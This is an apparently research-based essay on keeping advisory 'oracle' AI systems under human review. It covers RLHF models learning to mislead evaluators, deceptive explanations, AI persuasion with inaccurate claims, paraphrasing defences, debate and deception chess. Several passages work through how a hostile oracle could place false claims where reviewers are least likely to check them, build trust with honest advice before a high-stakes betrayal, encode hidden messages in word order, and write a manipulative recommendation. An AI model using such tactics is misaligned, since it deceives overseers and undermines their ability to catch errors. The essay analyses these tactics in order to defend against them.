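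Overwhelmed reviewers and reviewers who trust the machine both approve without comment, so pull request records don't show which kind of reviewer approved a change. An experiment could help distinguish them by giving people the same document with the same planted errors and telling half of them that a machine had written or approved it. On present evidence, workload explains more of the decline in careful review than automation bias does. This may not hold for an oracle with a long record of being right.

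### Three hundred claims in eight hours

Suppose a forty-page safety recommendation contains 300 claims and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 25 hours, so a reviewer with eight hours could check 96, or 32%. At the same density, the 1,147-page physics proof would contain about 8,600 claims and take one person about 90 eight-hour days to check, and many of those claims surely need more than five minutes.

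If one of the 300 claims is false and the reviewer picks claims at random, there is a 32% chance of checking the false one, and the reviewer might still miss the error. People in the experiment with five files found each planted bug about half the time. At that rate, the reviewer has about a 16% chance of catching the false claim.

Reviewers don't usually pick claims at random, though. Perhaps this one checks all 75 claims in the first ten pages and spends the remaining time on 21 of the other 225. An author who expects this will put the false claim after page ten. The chance that the reviewer checks it is then 21 in 225, or about 9%, and the chance of catching it falls below 5%. The author can predict this without seeing the reviewer's notes, because people's habits are similar enough to guess. In code review, the author can often influence the reading order too, through file names, since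 the most popular tools sort files alphabetically.

The author can also make the document longer. With another 300 harmless claims in the later pages, the same reviewer would have a 4% chance (21 in 525) of checking the false one and a 2% chance of catching it. An honest oracle might well add the same material to be thorough, so length alone isn't a sign of manipulation. A laboratory can still set a page limit or refuse to accept more claims than its staff have time to check.

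Drawing the claims to check at random after the document arrives would restore each claim's chance of being checked to 32%, but the reviewer would spend much of the day on claims that hardly matter. As a compromise, the reviewer could check the 48 most important claims and then draw another 48 at random from the remaining 252. Each of those 252 would have a 19% chance of being checked, about twice the chance the false claim had when the author hid it in the later pages. Adding a second reviewer would help much less if both had the same habits.

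All of this assumes that the fault lies in a single claim that a reviewer can check separately. But two claims might each be true under their own conditions even though no real system meets both sets of conditions. To notice this, a reviewer has to remember the first claim while reading the second, perhaps thirty pages later. A reviewer who spent the full 25 hours checking every claim separately might still miss the problem.

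## Experiments in which AI text convinced people of wrong answers

The reviewers of medical papers missed many errors, even though nobody had tested several versions of the text on other reviewers and kept the ones that got through. Training a language model on people's approval comes close to that kind of selection, because people approve some wrong answers that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human evaluators. They trained two small models, now several generations old, and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training.

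The first task was reading comprehension. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,800 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the argument.

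In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. All had experience with Python, the language of the programs, and could run the code and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

Live ratings would have been too expensive for training, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest out of an average of 34 official tests per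 problem.

Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings. The table's last column gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
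| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators of the trained model were wrong more than half the time. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, got worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. Laziness can't explain them either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

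Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It quoted irrelevant lines, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it stuck to one answer and invented quotations and statistics that supported it better. The mistakes in its programs also became harder to spot. For one problem, the trained model's wrong program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's. But the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test and had a separate function where the mistake was easy to find. The later one used nested loops that were hard to follow, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

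The share of approved answers that are wrong probably matters more to a laboratory than the false acceptance rate. If half of all submitted programs are wrong and reviewers approve 80% of the right ones, this share would rise from 27% to 37% with the programming figures from the table.

### How this can happen without intent

A program that passes the two simplest tests and fails the other 32 earns the full reward, so training makes such programs more common even if the model has no information about its evaluators. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the model had an incentive to mislead, but the results can be explained without assuming that it intended to.

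Training a model on human approval can make it more accurate but its errors harder to catch. Suppose a model's answers to one set of questions are 50% right, 20% wrong but plausible, and 30% obviously wrong, and raters reject only the obviously wrong ones. If training eliminates the answers raters reject, accuracy rises from 50% to 71% (50 of every 70 remaining answers). But false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, rises from 40% to 100% because only plausible wrong answers remain.

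On questions that the model can't answer correctly, training has no right answers to favour. If 20% of its answers are plausible but wrong and 80% are obviously wrong, removing the obviously wrong ones raises approval from 20% to 100% and leaves accuracy at zero. The same would apply to an oracle asked questions beyond its ability, and the operators might not know which questions those were.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. These models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. On the reading task their arguments remained unconvincing, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure. These findings are a good reason to reward an oracle for measured results wherever possible, but a laboratory seeking a new theory of safety has no correct answers to train on.

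Tools that look for deliberate deception may not help much either. The team tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from the team's own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a newer case in which developers trained a model on 80 tasks they knew were open to reward hacking, meaning a model could score well without doing what they wanted. The model's bad behaviour spread far beyond those tasks, yet it scored about as aligned overall as before on the standard audit.

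### A failed attempt to repeat the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that after training on the reading task, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause appeared to be the code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the model. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it rated 86–88% of examples as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The code gave the reward model none of the story.

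The model was therefore in much the same position as the one that had no right answers to favour. It usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could mainly improve how convincing its arguments were.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used general preferences, with a newer model that had room for the full story. They also gave the story to the reward model and let the new model reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text seems to explain why the original model learned so little, but not every difference between the two experiments. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, so the team couldn't afford to test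 the remaining changes separately.

This is a serious problem for the reading results. But the critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their corrected model still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people accept those answers. False acceptance can rise even when accuracy improves, as in the example with 70 remaining answers.

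The programming result has held up better, although that experiment's code also had faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues still say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect. However, the experiment had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

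Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that shortening inputs is common in training software. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. A commenter objects that the original paper presented its training as standard and that other researchers cited it on that basis.

The objection is fair if the question is what ordinary commercial training does. But for an oracle, the reward model that never saw the story is a reasonable comparison, because people rating a new safety theory may have little to go on except how well the oracle argues for it. Removing the model's own copy of the story is harder to defend, unless the oracle doesn't know the answer either. The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect than about the risk. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and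 say that this has already happened in commercial systems tuned on their users' reactions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), AI evaluators rather than people judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but the model still learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of them endorsed. A laboratory could stop training at peak accuracy only if it had the true answers for at least some problems.

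### Explanations for wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations protect readers by giving them something to check. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. Half saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. The team published the study in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

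A wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation misled readers further, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did.

The experiment somewhat favoured the deceiver, because the researchers selected the explanations for quality and checked their truth and logic. GPT-3, an early model, had written five honest and five deceptive explanations for each statement. The labels weren't perfect. One of the preprint's trivia examples labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the belief changes given here, which come from the headlines.

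Readers had some defence against bad logic. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the stated reasons didn't support the verdict. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. Training in logic therefore looks worthwhile, but it would help only against faulty inferences. It would not expose a safety theory whose conclusions follow logically from defining harm as physical injury.

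People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected by the wrong verdicts. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason. Because people rated their own knowledge, the result may reflect confidence more than expertise.

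Explanations can also help. Danry and colleagues cite one study in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI and another in which they improved decisions. They also cite evidence that people often don't think about an explanation unless something forces them to. These findings are consistent if explanations help only when they are easier to check than the answer. Pointing to a specific line in a log file makes a claim easy to verify, but adding three plausible facts from elsewhere gives the reader three more things to verify, and few readers will check them.

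### Persuasion by quantity

In two very large sets of trials, researchers studied persuasion on questions that mostly have no correct answer, so a change of opinion is not an error, and some of it may be a reasonable response to good evidence. But the researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation and checked their accuracy.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

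A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 10.6 points when it was told to provide facts and evidence. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points with each extra factual claim.

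Many of those claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive conditions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, would be inaccurate. The average across conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

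The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, the model made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. In another test, a program chose whichever of at least 12 candidate replies it predicted would change the reader's mind most. For the open models in that test, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the program did not take accuracy into account. An oracle tuned to write persuasive reports might also become less accurate as a side effect.

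The second set of trials compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were ordinary participants in online surveys. Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13.

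The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid for about eight hours of research. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This cut its messages from 294 words to about 55 and its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

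In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were tiny, but people were giving up real money instead of moving a slider.

In the result most relevant to reviewers, people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or invented things. People who received more inaccurate claims felt they had learned about as much as others did. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. This is bad news for the use of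 an oracle, because the laboratory was hoping that readers would catch errors the builders had missed.

### Whether specialists would be harder to convince

None of these trials used specialists judging a proposal in their own field with plenty of time to check it. The nearest equivalent is the group of ten programmers. They accepted a smaller share of wrong answers than the evaluators in the reading task, but their rate of false acceptance still rose by 18 points after the model's training. They could run the code, whereas most readers of a safety theory could not test it in a similar way, but the wrong programs passed the tests they thought to write.

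Knowledge of the subject seems to help a little. In the 2026 trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. These figures measure the AI's lead, not its total effect, and they come from the general public. A specialist who has spent ten years on a problem knows far more about it than these participants knew about their issues, and would probably reject many claims immediately, but might also accept a familiar-sounding claim without checking it.

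Technical questions also differ from political ones in that people can often test the answers. This should favour specialists if they have time to run the tests. But the system can write a technical claim almost instantly, while a reviewer might need five minutes to check it. Even if specialists are much better at checking, they may judge the claims they don't get to on the same impressions as everyone else.

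It's hard to say how far persuasion would keep growing with length. The effect can't stay at 0.3 points per claim, because a recommendation with 300 claims would then move opinion by 90 points. The 2026 results fit a curve in which each tripling of the number of claims adds roughly the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, so going from 37 to 300 would add about 8 more. But 300 claims is far beyond the data, and at some point readers presumably get bored and extra length stops persuading them.

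An oracle's recommendation is also a document, whereas the trials mostly used conversations. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants only read a 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, so removing it removed about 30% of the effect. This partly supports the 2012 advice against long talks with an oracle. However, the messages were also much shorter than the conversations, and a forty-page report would not be.

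Waiting also weakens the persuasion. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If a laboratory waited a month between reading a recommendation and voting on it, over half of the persuasive effect might fade, though reviewers might also forget some of the details. But participants had a few conversations at most, while operators would consult an oracle every week, and these trials didn't measure whether repeated exposure sustains the effect.

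The effect of an average shift on decisions also depends on how close reviewers already were to approving. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers approve a design only if they are at least 80% confident that it is safe, and an oracle's writing adds ten points to everyone's confidence. A reviewer who would have been 50% confident still rejects the design at 60%, and one who would have been 85% confident would have approved it anyway. Only reviewers who would have been between 70% and 80% confident change their verdict. If most of the oracle's earlier recommendations had been good, a large share of reviewers might well be in that range.

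## Rewriting an oracle's text before people read it

In the persuasion trials, people mostly read the AI's own words. A laboratory can prevent this by having a second person or system restate the oracle's answer in plain, uniform language, so that the operators who decide what to do never see the original. Unlike a filter, which either blocks an answer or lets it through, a rewriter passes on a reworded version.

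| Variant | What the operators read | What the oracle still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | Every point, in the rewriter's words | The facts, their order and the design |
| Summary | The points the rewriter considers important | The facts the rewriter can choose from, and the design |
| List of claims | Each claim next to its evidence | Which claims are on the list, and the design |
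| Reconstruction from a hint | A colleague's own argument, developed from a sentence or two | The direction of the work |

In a reconstruction, the rewriter might pass on only the central idea of a forty-page answer, such as testing a monitor on attacks its designers haven't seen. A researcher then works out whether the idea helps and writes the case for it. A 100-character hint carries about 100 bits, and the full document about 100,000. The researcher must be able to rebuild the argument, but developing an idea is often much easier than finding it. The oracle could still choose an idea that leads competent people to a flawed design.

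### An invented recommendation before and after rewriting

Suppose a laboratory has two monitors that watch for attempts to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It asks an oracle how to improve them and receives this answer:

> Your team has already done the hard part, and few laboratories could have come so far. One simple step remains. Replace both monitors with Monitor C before Friday's training run. In trials, Monitor C caught 48 of 50 copying attempts, while the better of your current monitors caught only 41. Every day of delay leaves your most valuable work exposed.

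A rewriter turns it into this:

> The oracle recommends replacing both monitors with Monitor C before Friday's training run. In trials, Monitor C caught 48 of 50 copying attempts. The better of the two current monitors caught 41.

The rewriter removed the flattery, the words "simple" and "only", and the warning about delay. It is less clear whether the rewriter should also have removed the deadline. The oracle may have mentioned Friday just to hurry the operators, but if Friday's run is the first with a model that could copy itself, they need to know. The rewriter can't tell from the text which is the case.

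The comparison misleads even if both numbers are true. The laboratory runs two monitors, but the oracle compared Monitor C with only one of them. Suppose the other current monitor caught 36 attempts. The two may miss different attempts, so together they could have caught anywhere from 41 to all 50. The oracle also left out the option of running all three. And if Monitor C watches only the network, it will miss somebody who copies the weights to a portable drive, while one of the current monitors might have caught them.

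A faithful paraphrase preserves all of these faults, and would preserve a lie too. If Monitor C had really caught 30 attempts, the oracle's text and the paraphrase would both say 48.

A list of claims would help a little more, because operators could see whether the oracle had supplied any trial records for the 48 catches. A blank space next to a claim is easier to notice than a missing reference in a fluent paragraph. But the list would have no entry for the option of running all three monitors.

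Paraphrasing works better against hidden codes, such as a pattern of synonyms that another copy of the oracle could read. A rewriter who chooses the words independently removes all 200 bits of free wording in the earlier forty-page example. The order and selection of claims can also carry a code. Ten claims can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, which gives the oracle about 22 bits unless the rewriter sorts them by a fixed rule. If the oracle picked those ten claims from 30 that it could have made, the selection carries about 25 more bits, which rewording can't remove.

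### How much of the persuasion is in the wording

No one seems to have tested this defence directly, though some experiments come close. A direct test would give some readers a persuasive AI text and others a paraphrase with the same facts, then compare their beliefs.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied what an AI did when it argued against conspiracy theories. The 2,193 American participants in their two experiments each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The table gives the average fall in confidence for the first experiment.

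| Instruction to the AI | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Inform the person instead of persuading | 11.6 points |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

The brief version used about half as many words. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated.

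So the AI still persuaded people without persuasive intent, with much shorter text, and even without a conversation, but it lost most of its effect without facts and reasoning. This fits the finding in the political trials that dense factual claims persuade people. The result is discouraging for paraphrasing, which is supposed to keep the facts. Without evidence, the AI still had about a third of its usual effect, and some of that may have come from its plain statement that the theory was false, which a paraphrase would also keep.

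However, the experiment could detect only large differences, and could easily have missed a change of style that removed a third of the effect. The AI was also arguing against conspiracy theories, where good evidence is usually available. An oracle defending a bad design would have less such evidence and might depend more on tone.

### Readers of slanted and corrected medical news

Medical researchers have compared what people believe after reading original and rewritten texts, although their rewriters did more than paraphrase. They removed "spin", which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues rewrote 30 news stories to remove the spin. They then asked 900 patients and caregivers to read one story each, in either version, and rate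 from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients.

For stories about laboratory and animal studies, the average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without it. The averages were 7.6 and 5.8 for early non-randomised human trials, and 7.2 and 4.9 for later randomised trials. Good rewriting can therefore considerably change what readers believe.

But the rewriters removed misleading interpretations, deleted or changed interviews in many of the stories, and added cautions. For example, they told readers of animal studies that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for use in patients. For the later trials, they could base cautions on the limitations listed in the published research. Someone rewriting an oracle's answer has no such independent report to consult.

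Spin seems to affect specialists too, though less. In an earlier trial described in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, cancer researchers rated treatments 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin. They also judged those trials less rigorous, so they apparently noticed a problem but still thought better of the treatment.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, used the 30 pairs of abstracts from that trial to test whether rewriting removes spin when the rewriter isn't looking for it. They asked 22 language models to summarise each abstract for a ten-year-old. Three AI models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and scored them 2.5 to 4.3 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10 when the original abstract had contained spin. The gap was about as large as when models rated the original abstracts, so simplifying the text had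 removed little or none of the spin.

For example, in one pair of abstracts, the version with spin described a breast cancer drug as at least as effective as its competitor and emphasised how long patients' responses lasted. The corrected version described the drug as not more effective. It also reported that 35.4% of patients on the drug had died, against 33.5% on the competitor, with no significant difference in the time until treatment failed. A rewriter with only the first version could have toned down the conclusion but not supplied the missing results.

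No people rated the simplified summaries, and the effect on human readers may be smaller. On a second set of 150 abstracts, with corrected versions written by an AI, the gaps were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. When Yun and colleagues asked the models to look for spin before rating the original abstracts, the average gap fell from 3.4 points to 1.1. It seems sensible to give an oracle's rewriter the same instruction, but the team didn't test whether it improves the summaries.

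### Errors that the rewriter adds

Rewriting can also make an honest answer less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten language models, of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether each text limited its conclusions to what the study had found. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the numbers or groups it applied to, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

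Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them. The same change would turn "In trials, Monitor C caught 48 of 50 copying attempts" into "Monitor C detects attempts to copy the weights".

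Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 summaries to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds by 76%. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones, but a laboratory should measure how often its own rewriter generalises conclusions before relying on that rewriter.

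Human experts overgeneralised less than the AI models. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries of the full articles that specialists had written for a medical journal's digest, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. The study compared summaries with the original text and did not test whether their conclusions were true, so a broader conclusion isn't necessarily false. But operators who read only the summary can't tell which limits the rewriter has dropped.

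AI rewriting also changes how confident a text sounds. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write paragraphs about political issues, then compared how readers perceived the writers from those paragraphs and from AI versions. The AI worked from the full paragraph, bullet points or just a rating of agreement. Overall, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale with AI help. The increase was about 18 points for those who had sounded least confident and about 3 for those who had sounded most confident.

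Rewriting in a uniform style can therefore make every claim sound confident. An oracle may be right to write "this establishes" about one claim and "this might suggest" about another. If the rewriter makes both sound equally certain, the operators lose a useful guide to which claim needs checking. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI had the whole paragraph to work from.

Rewriting may even make a text more persuasive. In a later experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI paragraphs that had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer moved opinion by 2.9 points more than human-written paragraphs did. Those that had changed impressions only a little had no significant advantage. The AI had written some of its paragraphs from bullet points or ratings, so new arguments may explain part of the difference.

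Checking the rewriter's work is hard. The writers in the main study could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time. Someone checking a paraphrase of an oracle's new theory would have a harder job than these writers, who knew exactly what they had meant.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether rewriting is worth these drawbacks. Suppose an oracle gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them harmful, and reviewers who read the originals accept five of the harmful ones. Rewriting removes enough persuasion to reduce that to four. But if the rewriter also introduces a serious mistake into two of the 90 sound recommendations and the reviewers miss one of them, they still accept five bad recommendations. The rewriter's mistakes are easier to find, though, because a comparison with the original can reveal them and nobody chose them to get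 past a reviewer.

Labelling manipulation avoids the loss of precision, since operators read the original text with warnings attached. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested labels on people talking to an AI agent that was trying to change their beliefs. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's objective without labels, but only 3.3 points when an interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. This is a large effect, but an operator wouldn't learn from a label identifying flattery that Monitor C ignores portable drives.

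### Whether the interpreter can be trusted

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom objected in 2012 that an AI that interprets an oracle's output for people brings its own security risks. An interpreter that could explain a new theory of safety could also mislead readers about it. A laboratory that doesn't trust its oracle would then depend on a second capable system to describe what the oracle wrote.

A less capable interpreter is easier to trust but more likely to misunderstand the new parts of a theory, which are the parts operators most need explained. This matters less when the interpreter only has to turn English into plainer English. A modest language model can delete flattery, and if it works on one sentence at a time, it has little opportunity to pursue a plan across the document, but it is also unlikely to notice that two claims on different pages conflict.

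Even an interpreter with no goals of its own can pass on the oracle's influence. The oracle could write for the interpreter instead of the operators, using phrases that a language model tends to preserve or arguments that it is likely to accept. Spin influenced all 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested more than it had influenced the cancer researchers. Newer models may be less susceptible, but a laboratory could still end up relying on an interpreter that is easier to mislead than the experts it is meant to protect.

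A human interpreter has to read the original text and can be misled too. The laboratory can limit the damage by giving the interpreter no vote on the recommendation and no further contact with the oracle. Then, even if the oracle completely convinces the interpreter, they can influence the decision only through the rewritten text, which a colleague who also has no vote can compare with the original.

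## Using several advisers or several reviewers

An interpreter changes how an oracle's answer reads, but the operators still depend on that oracle for the content. A laboratory could instead put its question to several oracles and let them criticise each other's answers. It could also give one answer to several reviewers and act only if enough of them approve. Both arrangements work only to the extent that the oracles or reviewers make different mistakes.

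### Chess advice that may be hostile

Chess suits experiments on bad advice because chess programs play far better than people and can evaluate suggested moves afterwards. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes two kinds of chess oracle, a friendly one trained to help the player it advises win and a hostile one trained to make the player lose. The player knows how likely each kind is, but not which one is giving the advice. Hostile oracles are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player benefits only by telling some of the good advice from the bad.

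A hostile oracle has to steer the game to a position where a losing move looks good, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obviously terrible moves. A friendly oracle's job is harder than it seems, because the best move sometimes looks bizarre to people and a hostile oracle can copy any reassurance the friendly one offers.

Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to work out when good advice from an oracle should lead someone to trust it. The player opens two doors and gets a suggestion from the oracle before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would not, because it would be giving away the great prize just to keep the player from the small one. A player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can therefore trust the second.

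Suppose one of the doors now has a trap behind it that goes off only if the player opens that door second. The great prize is worth 10, the small prize 1 and the trap −100. A hostile oracle will let the player win 10 in order to cause a loss of 100, so finding the great prize no longer shows which kind of oracle the player has.

Safety recommendations look more like the game with the trap. A hostile oracle could give fifty useful answers about small monitors, because those answers matter much less to it than influence over the design of a powerful AI. A good record is still evidence that an oracle is competent, but it's poor evidence about what the oracle would do when the stakes are much higher.

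The 2021 paper reported no experiment, but in late 2023 a LessWrong user named Zane organised games that tried a version of the idea with human advisers. In these games, called deception chess, a weak player faced a chess program and took advice from three stronger players in a group chat. Two of the three secretly wanted the player to lose.

The first player won, which is mildly encouraging, but he hadn't worked out whom to trust. Afterwards he thought one of the two liars was 70% likely to be honest. The liars suggested good moves for much of the game to gain his confidence, and these moves seem to have helped him more than their bad advice hurt him. The honest adviser once recommended a poor queen move, and a liar talked the player out of it. Later the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that he believed was winning, but the player refused because it looked suspicious.

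The second player was a beginner with stronger advisers, and he lost. He was running out of time when he made the decisive blunder on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a mistake. He also had trouble with chess notation and thought that only one adviser was lying. Because he couldn't follow specific sequences of moves, the advisers had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his suggestions. The result fits the worry that a larger gap in skill helps the liars, but Zane organised only two games, and they differed in too many ways to show why he lost.

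Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried something closer to written advice. He played two "AIs" that recommended different moves in the same position, at least one of them deceptively, and answered readers' questions as each. One reader questioned both at length and even bluffed about ignoring them to see their reactions. The reader ended up 75% confident in the deceptive one and chose its move, which turned a clearly better position into a clearly worse one. The honest adviser could have exposed the flaw, but the reader had tested other replies to the move and never asked about the one that refuted it. In another exchange, the reader could not check lines of play three or more moves deep.

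In chess, an adviser can change the result of a game by influencing only a few moves. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measured how much a player gains by secretly using a chess program for a few well-chosen moves. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, White's average score rose from 0.51 to 0.67 with one such move and to 0.91 with four. The program's moves were helpful and the player always followed them, so the figures don't carry over directly to hostile advice. But they suggest that an adviser who is honest on 39 moves out of 40 can still decide a game.

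### Debate between two AI systems

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems by rewarding the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Checking all 300 claims in the earlier example of a forty-page recommendation would take a reviewer 25 hours. If a second system is rewarded for finding the one false claim and points it out, the reviewer needs only five minutes to check it, plus the time to read the objection. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2018 proposal included a proof that perfectly played debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in a class called PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on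 the small final question.

The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model argued about a question on a science-fiction story that they could read and the judge could not. A program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

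| Help for the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

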